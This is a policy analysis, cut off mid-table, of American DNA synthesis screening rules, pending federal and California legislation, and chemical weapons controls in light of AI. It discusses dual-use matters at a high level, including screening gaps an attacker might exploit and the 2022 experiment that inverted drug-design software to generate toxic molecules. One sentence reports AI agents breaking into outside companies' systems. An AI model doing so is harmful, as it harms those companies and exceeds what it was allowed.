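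The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. That means they will be fully in force in October 2027. The stages are necessary because each depends on an earlier one. NIST cannot verify screeners until it has standards, suppliers cannot qualify without a verified screener, and laboratories cannot buy from certified suppliers until some are certified. Once fully in force, the policy will supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance.

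By then, the biologist who ordered the 1,000-nucleotide gene will have one new task, checking that her supplier is on the public list. She will not see most of the other changes. But if her order matches a sequence of concern, she may have to explain the order in more detail, and the government may learn of it.

### Private buyers and foreign suppliers

Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy but point out that it leaves much uncovered. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse and is glad that the government has started to act.

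The largest gap is that a company, private laboratory or individual without federal funding can still buy from any supplier willing to sell. According to NTI, the text calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but it has no mechanism to achieve this.

The policy will probably affect more orders than it legally covers. A supplier that wants to keep its university customers must pay for a verified screener and train staff to use it. It may then find it simpler to screen all customers' orders, which Esvelt hopes companies will do. Universities may also extend the rule to privately funded work, as Texas A&M did in 2025.

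But this spillover is weakest among suppliers that sell only to private customers. As NTI points out, they have little reason to take on the cost of screening, and somebody planning an attack can choose one of them. If 95% of the market screened carefully, an attacker would need to find only one company in the other 5%. The policy would still make that search harder and perhaps more conspicuous, which could stop an impatient or poorly informed attacker but would do less against a patient one.

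NTI wants Congress to close this gap, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, such as the bills now before both chambers. Their support is partly self-interested, since they already pay for screening and some of their competitors do not. It is still useful evidence that screening is affordable, because they would have to do it themselves. The AI executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, but they have less to lose, since ChinaTalk notes that such a rule would put most of the burden on DNA suppliers and little on AI developers.

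Foreign suppliers present a similar difficulty. Gronvall objects that the policy applies only within the United States, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Hopkins is more hopeful, arguing that American market-access requirements may lead foreign companies to adopt screening for commercial reasons, without a treaty. This is plausible for a company that wants to sell to American universities, but not for one with no American customers.

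### Older machines, short strands and other routes

The rule on benchtop machines applies only to new ones. Gronvall worries that people could misuse the many existing machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs, and the owner of a working machine may see no reason to exchange it for one that can block a job.

The 2024 framework partly addressed this problem. Benchtop machines consume chemicals, and some work only with supplies from their own manufacturer. Under the framework, manufacturers were expected to sell such supplies only to legitimate users, even if nobody had checked the user when the machine was first sold. This can limit the use of old equipment, because a synthesizer is of little use without chemicals, but it does not work for machines that accept supplies from other companies.

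Esvelt also considers some important terms in the new policy vague. He questions its 50-nucleotide minimum because a determined person could still obtain material that no single supplier would recognise as dangerous. Lowering the minimum would add many false alarms and would not fully solve this problem, because each supplier sees only its own orders. Letting authorities compare reports from different suppliers may help more, but screeners report only orders they have flagged, so orders that each look harmless would still go unreported.

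Gronvall objects more broadly that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA, when there are many other ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. This limits what any screening rule can achieve. The usual reply is that synthesis matters most for designs that do not exist in nature, because nobody can steal or isolate a sample of them. Screening will become more valuable if AI mainly increases the number of such designs, but if AI mainly helps people work with existing organisms, they may be able to get what they need without ordering synthetic DNA.

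### NIST's workload and money

The whole arrangement depends on NIST, which has received new duties without enough new money to carry them out. According to NTI, the text makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy points out that NIST must do a lot of work in a short time and that nobody knows whether the money will arrive.

NIST already had a programme on the subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, and Hopkins describes its benchmarks for screening as maturing. But verifying every screener, testing suppliers and keeping a sensitive list up to date is a bigger job than writing a benchmark. If the agency fell behind, the government would have to postpone the purchasing rule or approve screeners after a superficial check. Superficial approval might be worse than a delay, which would at least be visible, because universities would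 trust the public list and stop asking questions of their own.

Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules it must follow. NIST will need advice from companies that make screening software, since they understand it best, but each would benefit from a standard that suited its product. Publishing screeners' test results could limit this problem, though NIST would have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

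Esvelt expects the policy to create a huge amount of work for university biosafety officers, who also have to deal with the July policy on high-risk research. As with that policy, small institutions will probably find the extra work hardest to manage.

The policy may also not last. Like most federal measures in this field, it is executive policy, and it calls for a review at least every four years. Suppliers had barely a year to prepare for the 2024 framework before Executive Order 14292 reopened it for revision, so a company considering new screening equipment may reasonably wonder how long the latest rules will last.

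Gronvall considers screening necessary, but only one measure among many. She would put more money into developing vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

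## Laws that would make DNA screening universal

Two bills in Congress would require suppliers to screen DNA orders no matter who the customer is, which would cover the privately funded orders that the November 2026 policy leaves out. California has already enacted a law of this kind, but it relies on a federal standard that the White House replaced five weeks after the governor signed the law.

### Why a supplier might not screen

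A supplier pays for screening, but nearly all of the benefit goes to the people an attack would have hurt. Customers have little reason to pay extra for screening, because they receive the same DNA either way.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a gene for $100 and makes a $10 profit after spending $3 on screening. A competitor with the same costs that skips screening can charge $98, win some of the first company's customers and still make $11 per sale. The first company can then accept fewer sales, cut its profit or screen less thoroughly. According to NTI, the preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

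Some suppliers seem to skip screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports a universal rule, cites recent tests in which several American companies were willing to ship fragments of viruses on the federal select agent list to home addresses without asking questions. A fragment is far from being a working virus, and the tests don't show how common such suppliers are.

The federal purchasing rule gives suppliers without university customers no new reason to screen. It could even make the problem at these suppliers slightly worse, if buyers who dislike answering questions turn to the companies least likely to ask.

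### What S. 3741 would require

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced their bill on 29 January 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 3741*, 2026). According to Cotton's office, its supporters include the DNA companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, as well as Aclid, which sells screening software.

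The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding rules for companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA and sell it to people in the United States, and for companies that make and sell synthesis machines there. The bill mentions resellers only in connection with machines, so a company that buys finished DNA and resells it might not be covered.

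Suppliers would have to screen for every sequence on a list kept by Commerce and verify the identity and legitimacy of their customers. The bill leaves Commerce to decide the minimum length of DNA that must be screened and how a benchtop machine should check what its owner tries to make. That makes the law easier to update, but it also means Congress would be voting on a requirement whose cost depends heavily on Commerce's later choices.

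Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years. It could add a sequence to the list provisionally through a fast procedure, which might include automated searches of the scientific literature. NIST would test screening methods and develop models that predict what a sequence does.

Each supplier sees only its own orders, a weakness that the November policy mostly leaves in place. One clause addresses this by requiring suppliers to be able to send information about orders for "potential sequences of concern" to a shared system that compares orders across companies. The system, run by Commerce or an independent organisation, would have to protect customers' privacy, which matters to drug companies because their sequences can be valuable secrets. How much it detected would depend on how broadly Commerce defined "potential".

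To check compliance, Commerce would set up audits and send suppliers test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its certified status. The bill does not expressly prohibit a supplier without that status from selling to private customers, so the Attorney General would have to sue.

A court could then order the supplier to stop the violation and pay a penalty of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company. It is unclear whether these limits apply to each violation or to the whole case. The penalty clause also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. The mistake is easy for Congress to correct, but it is a sign that the text needs work.

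Some of the bill's provisions are meant to limit the burden on ordinary science. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the Commerce Department would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Suppliers could also ask the government for help with ambiguous matches.

The bill does not require suppliers to keep records for any set period or report suspicious customers to the police, although Commerce might add a record-keeping requirement to make audits possible. It authorises no money, so NIST would have much the same funding problem as under the November policy. The bill also does not shield suppliers from lawsuits over misused DNA or give victims a new right to sue.

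The bill would also require all recipients of federal funds to buy only from compliant suppliers, while the November policy focuses on life sciences funding. But the bill's penalty clause covers only the screening duties, so a university that broke the buying rule would face no fine under it. The new regulations would replace earlier federal guidelines only if those were voluntary. The November policy is mandatory for laboratories that accept that funding, so it might stay in force alongside the new law, and someone would have to reconcile the two.

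The table compares the bill with the November policy and with California's law, AB 1864.

| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 | California AB 1864 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Laboratories with federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Makers that sell DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States | Makers that produce DNA, RNA or benchtop machines in California or sell them there |
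| Source of the technical rules | NIST | Commerce, with NIST | The September 2024 federal framework |
| Shortest DNA covered | 50 nucleotides | Commerce decides | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from 13 October 2027 |
| Proof of compliance | Federal verification and testing | Audits and random test orders | The company's own public statement |
| Record-keeping | At least eight years | No set period | As the framework provides |
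| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding for the buyer | Up to $500,000 or $750,000 for the supplier | Up to $5,000 a day for the supplier |

### The House bill and the end of the Congress

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The bill's stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That phrase may mean that the bill covers exports more broadly than S. 3741 does, or it may simply invoke Congress's constitutional power over trade.

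NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to merge them. The combined version it describes would go further than S. 3741 by clearly covering resellers and sales to foreign customers, and by having NIST test screening software against sequences designed by AI.

Both bills were pending in mid-November 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, they will lapse unless they pass before the 120th Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress usually passes in December. But NTI was aiming for enactment early in the new Congress, which suggests it did not expect this year's defence act to include a screening mandate.

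Two earlier bills on DNA screening did not become law. Congress Docket's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* shows that a House bill of July 2023 would have directed the Department of Health and Human Services to make screening compulsory. It went to a committee three days later and stayed there. A more modest bill would have had NIST research better screening standards but would not have required anyone to use them. It was introduced in July 2024 and died on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

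Supporters of the NIST bill introduced a new version, H.R. 3029, in 2025. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* shows that it came to the House floor under a procedure for bills with broad support. It reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, and will lapse too unless the Senate acts quickly. The bill would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50. That money would be useful whether or not Congress also made screening compulsory.

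Even a law passed early in 2027 would take time to affect private orders. If S. 3741 became law in March 2027 as written, Commerce would have until March 2028 to issue its rules. It might miss that deadline, as the White House did when it replaced the 2024 framework.

### The open letter from AI companies

In June 2026, 69 leaders in AI and national security signed an open letter urging Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and keep a record of each order. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a newsletter from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which advises Congress. The signers argued that these rules are needed because AI and biotechnology are converging while demand for synthetic DNA grows.

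The letter's request for record-keeping goes beyond what S. 3741 expressly provides. Screening can stop only the orders that a supplier recognises as dangerous, but records can also help investigators trace an order that got through. A buyer who knows this may be less willing to place a dangerous order.

One objection is that AI executives are recommending duties for another industry. Universal screening would make their own products safer to sell, because a chatbot's advice is less useful to an attacker who cannot get the DNA. DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. After an attack, an AI company could also blame the supplier that filled the order. Legislators who passed a screening law might think they had dealt with AI's biological risks and lose interest in regulating the models themselves.

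These are good reasons to be wary of the signatories' motives, but weaker reasons to oppose the policy. Large DNA suppliers that would have to follow the rules have also endorsed S. 3741. The bill takes no duty away from AI developers, and Congress could regulate both industries. The more reasonable worry is that Congress may pass only one law on this subject, and AI companies would clearly prefer this one.

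### California's AB 1864

California's governor signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. Under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026), a company may not make synthetic DNA or RNA in California, or sell or deliver it to a customer there, unless the company follows the federal screening framework as revised in September 2024. The same applies to makers of benchtop synthesizers. Each company must also post a public statement that it complies.

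The framework covers order and customer screening, reports of suspicious orders, record-keeping and data protection. AB 1864 makes every "should" in the framework a legal requirement for all suppliers the law covers, but anything the framework "encouraged" remains advice. The law places no duties on customers.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) gives the same figure for the final version. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026) lists a limit of $1,000 a day in the version that legislators considered in June. A violation would reach the $750,000 maximum for a company in S. 3741 after 150 days at $5,000 a day, compared with 750 days at $1,000 a day.

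The law sets no general start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed the year before. It gives companies longer to meet the framework's harder requirements. No requirement the framework scheduled for 13 October 2026 or later applies in California before 13 October 2027. The delayed requirements include the change from 200 to 50 nucleotides and a duty to look at a customer's orders together instead of one at a time.

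AB 1864 makes the September 2024 text of the federal framework the "sole operative version", so a later federal revision or successor changes nothing in California unless the state legislature amends the law. The November policy therefore does not change AB 1864, and suppliers will have to declare publicly that they follow a framework the federal government has abandoned.

Supporters of the bill wrote, in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that the state's health department would have limited power to replace the 2024 framework with later federal guidelines. The enacted law does not include that power, which might have let California move to the new federal standard without another vote.

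Fixing the text has some advantages, though. The framework was already under revision when the bill passed, and nobody knew what would replace it or when. If California had required suppliers to follow whatever federal framework was in force, a president could have weakened the state's law by withdrawing the framework. Companies can also read the 2024 text now.

For most of 2027, the federal and California standards should conflict little in practice. A supplier that prepares for the stricter federal policy will probably also meet most of California's requirements. The 50-nucleotide threshold also takes effect at almost the same time under both standards, because the federal policy's 340-day schedule, counted from its publication, ends two days before California's date.

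California suppliers will face a harder problem from October 2027, when they must also screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Ram reported that the federal guidance on this standard was still missing in early October 2026, and officials have little reason to write it now that the framework is gone. Unless the legislature acts first, suppliers would have to guess what the standard requires, and a judge might eventually decide whether they guessed correctly. NIST's new standards would be a natural guide, but AB 1864 does not make following them a defence.

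California's AB 1864 may preserve the old framework's limits on who can buy supplies for benchtop machines. But it requires a manufacturer to follow the framework only for equipment that the manufacturer produces, sells or delivers, so it is unclear whether the limits apply to machines sold before the law took effect.

Enforcement is likely to be the law's main weakness. No state agency inspects suppliers or sends them test orders, so the Attorney General will have to learn of a violation from a competitor, an employee or a researcher. The bill may have had to omit these checks to avoid a veto. In 2021 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required suppliers to belong to an industry consortium or have the state health department verify their screening. He objected to the way it funded the new programme, and AB 1864 avoids that objection because it creates no programme that needs funding.

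### Cost and the small supplier

Making screening universal is probably worth the money, although the public evidence is thin. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a screening mandate.

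Any such figure depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody can measure either well. Still, the costs would exceed the benefits only if the analysis overstated the benefits by more than a factor of three and a half. The ratio is also an average, and the last few suppliers to start screening may add more safety than the average supplier does, because an attacker would look for suppliers that don't yet screen.

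Screening would cost small companies more per order than large ones, because much of the expense is fixed, including software, training and a qualified person to review matches. If these cost $150,000 a year (another invented figure), a company with a million orders a year would spend 15 cents on each, while one with 10,000 would spend $15. Free software can reduce the expense, but companies would still have to pay someone to review the matches.

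A large supplier may therefore support a mandate partly because it would hurt smaller competitors. Hovde and colleagues argue instead that uniform standards prevent regulatory capture. That is plausible if the government writes the standard and tests everyone in the same way, but less so if established companies control who qualifies. California's 2021 bill carried that risk because it made membership in the industry's own consortium one route to compliance.

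Hopkins recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry, which would let small suppliers share the fixed costs by hiring the same specialist. Under S. 3741, the government would also help companies with ambiguous orders, which would be most useful to those without their own biosecurity expert. Congress could go further and pay for that help, since screening benefits the public.

### Orders from abroad and the case for one rule

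S. 3741 would apply to foreign companies that sell DNA to people in the United States, but it would be hard to enforce. An American court can order a foreign company to stop violating the law, but it has little power over one with no American assets or staff, and the bill creates no border checks on parcels. The threat of enforcement would work best on large foreign suppliers that want to keep their American customers.

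The bill covers only sales to people in the United States, so an American company could screen its domestic orders and ship the same DNA abroad unchecked. AB 1864 would cover anything a supplier produces in California, wherever the customer lives. An outbreak that began overseas could easily reach the United States, so NTI's proposal to include foreign customers seems right.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins suggests aligning American requirements with international ISO standards. A supplier could then satisfy several governments with one system, which would lower its compliance costs, and careless companies would have fewer countries where they could do business.

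The case for one national rule is stronger for DNA than for most products. A state can protect its residents from most dangerous products by regulating sales within its borders, but an outbreak could start with DNA that someone in another state ordered from a supplier there. In his 2021 veto message, Newsom asked whether "a patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best approach to an international problem.

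AB 1864 adds less to such a patchwork than it might have, because it copied a federal text instead of writing a new one. It also treats Californian and out-of-state companies alike, which is why the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis concludes that it should survive a challenge under the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade. But the federal change in November shows how quickly even a copied standard can come to differ from its source, and other states might copy a different version.

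S. 3741 has no clause on state law, so it would not by itself create a single national rule. Courts would normally set aside a state requirement that made it impossible to follow the federal one, but states could keep or add stricter duties that were compatible with it. Congress could instead expressly override state screening laws, as some members want to do with state AI laws. An override would be easier to justify for screening than for AI, provided that the federal rules covered every supplier and were already in force. If Congress overrode AB 1864 on the day it passed a bill, private orders in California could go without any binding screening rule for a year or more while Commerce wrote the replacement.

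## Chemical weapons: precursors, facilities and the limits of the DNA approach

A law that made every supplier screen every DNA order would do nothing about chemical weapons. Someone making a chemical weapon buys from a market where almost every product has an ordinary use. The main American controls on that market are older than modern AI, and Congress let one of the most important expire in July 2023.

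### Why DNA screening has no chemical equivalent

Toxic chemicals, unlike contagious viruses, do not multiply after release, so the harm they do depends largely on how much an attacker has. A tiny amount of a virus could start an outbreak, but a chemical attack on many people takes a large amount of the chemical as well as knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own chemical plant, and still fell far short of what it had planned.

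Chemical weapons are harder to police than their need for quantity would suggest, because industry handles dangerous chemicals in enormous amounts. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimate that chemicals go into 96% of the goods manufactured in the United States. In 2023 about 45,000 American facilities produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals. Rather than make a chemical, an attacker might only need to steal one or release it where it is stored. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals.

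A supplier can also learn much more from a DNA order than from a chemical order. The sequence describes the product, and software can compare it with known threats. An industrial precursor is the same whether the buyer makes pesticides or weapons, so the seller can learn little except by looking at the buyer. Chemists can often make the same molecule from different starting materials, so there is often no single product that everyone has to order. Governments have therefore tried instead to control chemicals by listing the most dangerous ones, licensing exports and securing the places that hold large stocks.

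### The Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it, so the ban already covers new molecules designed with AI. Monitoring under the Convention, however, relies on three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which are organized roughly by how much legitimate use the chemicals have. The Department of Commerce requires American companies to declare their activities involving scheduled chemicals above certain annual quantities.

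| Category | What it contains | When an American site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and their closest precursors, with little or no other use | Production above 100 grams in total |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with some commercial use | Production, processing or consumption above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry makes in large quantities | Production above 30 tonnes |
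| Other organic chemicals | Most carbon-based chemicals outside the schedules | Production above 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for certain types |

The United States passes these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international body in The Hague. OPCW inspectors, escorted by American officials, can visit many of the declared sites to check them against the declarations. The rules also restrict trade in scheduled chemicals with the few countries outside the Convention.

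This system was designed to stop governments from hiding weapons programmes inside their chemical industries, and it suits that purpose. It is much less suited to finding a small group of criminals, who would not file a declaration and might need quantities too small to require one.

The lists also change slowly. After a nerve agent attack in England in 2018, member states agreed to add new groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty was written. They took effect in 2020. AI could make the delay more serious. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of 15 experts, warns that thousands of potential relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

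The working group suggests that the OPCW use AI to look for these chemicals, and for ways of making known agents without the scheduled precursors. This seems sensible, since the OPCW cannot close a gap it doesn't know about. But the results would be as useful to an attacker as to an inspector, so the OPCW would have to keep most of them secret while persuading 193 member states to act on them.

### Export licences

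The Department of Commerce also requires licences to export many precursors and some equipment, such as certain reactors and storage tanks. Its lists follow those of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls so that a buyer refused in one member country cannot get the same goods from another. A broader rule requires a licence for any product, listed or not, if the exporter knows it is meant for chemical weapons.

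These rules can slow a foreign weapons programme, but they do not apply to sales between American states. The broader rule also depends on what the exporter knows, so a company that asks its customers no questions may never trigger it, unless the company has ignored obvious warning signs.

Remote laboratories, where customers work through a screen, raise a newer difficulty. The OPCW report cites research from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found they may transfer technology as well as materials. A foreign customer could have an experiment done in the United States and receive only the data. The laboratory might need a licence to send some kinds of data, but a company that ships no goods may not think of itself as an exporter.

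### What the lapsed facility standards required

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) covered chemical stocks inside the country. DHS set up the programme in 2007, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it.

A facility first had to tell the government if it held, or planned to hold, more than a set quantity of any of about 300 "chemicals of interest". The list covered chemicals that someone could release on site, steal for use elsewhere or sabotage. The agency then decided which facilities were high-risk, mainly from the quantities and concentrations of chemicals they held. By 2023 it had classed about 3,200 facilities, or 7% of the total, as high-risk. The law exempted some sites, including public water systems and facilities already regulated under maritime security law.

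Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including ones on fences, access control and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the agency could order a facility to correct any failings. GAO reports that inspectors found incomplete intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. Federal guidance also encouraged facilities that shipped dangerous chemicals to check their customers, which was probably the closest chemical equivalent to the customer screening that DNA suppliers do.

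The programme also required facilities to have staff and unescorted visitors to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. About 500,000 people were under continuous vetting when the programme ended. According to DHS, the checks identified 13 people on the list over the programme's life.

Thirteen is a small number, and being on the watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack. But the checks cost the agency only about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar for each person under vetting, and they may have deterred some people with terrorist ties from applying for jobs. Companies cannot do the vetting themselves because they have no access to the watchlist.

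### Congress has not restored the programme

The House voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend CFATS for two years, according to *230926 H R 4470 CFATS Reauthorization Senate* (2023), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter urging senators to do the same. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, then blocked the extension. He objected that the programme favoured big businesses that could afford compliance officers and duplicated other agencies' work, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. Bloomberg Government reports that he would not allow fast-track passage unless the Senate also voted on a separate bill to analyse duplicative federal regulations.

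Paul's complaint about small companies deserves some sympathy, since fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on them, as they do in DNA screening. But the programme applied its main duties to only 7% of facilities, and the business lobby itself wanted to keep it. Merging any overlapping rules would be a better response to duplication than ending watchlist checks, which no company can carry out alone.

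The programme was still lapsed after three years, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. The House bill would have extended it only until July 2025.

Facilities now decide how much security they need. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* encourages them to maintain their measures and offers voluntary help through the ChemLock programme. But CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency has stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

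The auditors recommended that CISA find a voluntary way for companies to have staff vetted. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and then asked the auditors to count the recommendation as implemented, arguing that its existing services were enough. The auditors kept it open. A voluntary scheme would be much weaker than the old programme, since the most careless facilities would be the least likely to join, but it would help companies that want to check their staff and currently can't.

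AI makes the lapse somewhat more important. The OPCW report lists cyber threats to chemical facilities among the security concerns AI raises, and the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems make that concern more credible. Plants no longer have to meet a federal cybersecurity standard under CFATS, and the agency has cut back its on-site help with security testing and cyber incidents.

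### The 40,000 molecules of 2022

The best-known evidence about AI and chemical weapons came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how people might misuse its technology, a question its researchers had never considered.

The researchers' software proposed new molecules and scored each one, normally rewarding useful effects and penalising predicted toxicity. For the exercise, they made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and some new molecules that the software scored as even more toxic. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, one of the researchers, reproduces this account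 from the paper he published with Fabio Urbina and two colleagues in 2022.

Nobody made any of the molecules, the researchers did not check whether anyone could, and every toxicity figure was a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, sensibly concludes that the experiment shows how easily people can redirect such software, but not that the resulting molecules are toxic.

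In the blog post *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". He has a point, because an attacker needs only one molecule, and the known agents have already worked. A long list of untested candidates adds little unless one of them is easier to make or escapes a control that applies to the known agents.

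Making an unfamiliar molecule is also harder than making a familiar one. Margaret Kosal, a security scholar quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, says such tools may help an extremely motivated group, such as a state programme, design toxic compounds. The group would still need expertise and materials to make and safely handle them, and nobody would have studied how a new compound behaves.

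### Newer tools for planning and making chemicals

Since 2022, attention has moved from inventing molecules to working out how to make them. Retrosynthesis software starts with the desired molecule and works backwards to simpler ingredients. According to the OPCW report, AI versions can help chemists find a synthesis route and choose materials and conditions, which lowers the technical barriers to planning and saves time. Some software suppliers do little or nothing to verify their users, and anyone can run the open-source tools on their own computer.

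The report draws on published research and expert presentations, and includes no test of whether a novice with these tools could make anything. Nobody appears to have published a chemical counterpart to the 2025 laboratory trial in biology. Anthropic's capability levels group chemical and biological weapons together, but most public evidence concerns biology, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much current models help with chemistry.

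Automated laboratories could eventually weaken the physical barriers too. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the work. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. RAND identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories in 2025, though the most advanced systems remain largely in research settings.

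A cloud laboratory's customer may never buy a precursor or a piece of equipment, so the OPCW's experts warn that monitoring purchases may give "only a partial picture". But the provider can see and record every instruction, which isn't possible with a private laboratory. Cloud laboratories could make misuse easier or harder, depending mostly on whether providers check what customers ask for.

### What the AI rules say about chemistry

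Chemical weapons appear in most of the new AI rules, usually in the same phrase as biological ones. The state laws on frontier developers name them in their definitions of catastrophic risk, and CAISI's agreements cover them. But few of these rules have provisions specific to chemistry. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences, but not for models trained on chemical data. A drug-design model like the one Urbina's team used would fall outside the state laws for the same reasons as most biological models.

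Two federal documents from 2024 addressed the subject. One, a DHS report requested by Biden's order, warned that weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely. CFATS had lapsed less than a year earlier. The office responsible for the report has been losing some of its functions to other offices under instructions that accompanied a 2026 spending law.

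In October 2024 CAISI's predecessor asked the public how developers should test and safeguard chemical and biological AI models. The request for information covered specialised design tools as well as chatbots, and was broader than most of the laws that followed. It imposed no obligations and does not appear to have led to any binding rule.

### Should chemical makers check their customers?

Custom-synthesis firms make molecules to order, mostly for drug companies and research laboratories. They are the closest chemical equivalent to DNA suppliers, because the customer tells them what to make. No federal law appears to require them, or cloud laboratories, to screen every order and verify every customer. Both must obey the schedules, the export rules and the criminal ban, but these apply only to certain chemicals, to exports, or to a company that knows what its customer intends.

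The OPCW's experts suggest that companies selling AI synthesis tools could verify users' identities and, where appropriate, their affiliations and purposes. The companies could also block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. The experts also want the OPCW to keep a list of suppliers and to help governments recognise signs of misuse, such as repeated high-risk requests with no clear research purpose. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate AI, so all of this would depend on persuasion unless national governments made it law.

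Ekins and his colleagues have proposed similar limits, including waiting lists and online access that lets the developer control how people use a model. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes censoring sensitive data before anyone trains a model on it. As in biology, neither approach can do much about models and data that people have already downloaded.

A duty to screen orders, placed on custom-synthesis firms and cloud laboratories, would apply wherever a molecule's design came from. Firms could compare each order with the chemical weapons schedules, verify the customer, keep records and report serious concerns. Chemists must understand a molecule reasonably well to make it safely, so they may notice a dangerous order that automated screening of the kind DNA suppliers use would miss.

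Such a duty would still be harder to write than a DNA screening law. A new molecule might not match anything on a list, and software that predicts toxicity would flag many legitimate drugs, some of which are highly toxic at the wrong dose. Drug companies would worry about trade secrets, and foreign firms could take the orders that American ones refused.

Federal drug law offers a partial model. Companies that sell certain chemicals used to make illegal drugs must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. These rules show that customer checks can work alongside a large legitimate market, but drug makers have repeatedly avoided them by switching to chemicals not yet covered.

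## Models, users or supply chains: comparing where the duty falls

A chatbot's refusal, an AI company's identity check and a chemical seller's questions can all hinder the same person. Legislators can require more than one of them, but each costs money and obstructs some honest work. So far, the California, New York and Illinois laws put their duties on large AI developers, while the White House's DNA screening policy of November 2026 puts them on suppliers and their customers. The Congressional Research Service observes that the policy does "not necessarily" put duties on the developers of AI models or biological design software.

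### The same five questions for each target

The table compares the three targets under rules that governments had adopted by mid-November 2026.

| | AI models | Users | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
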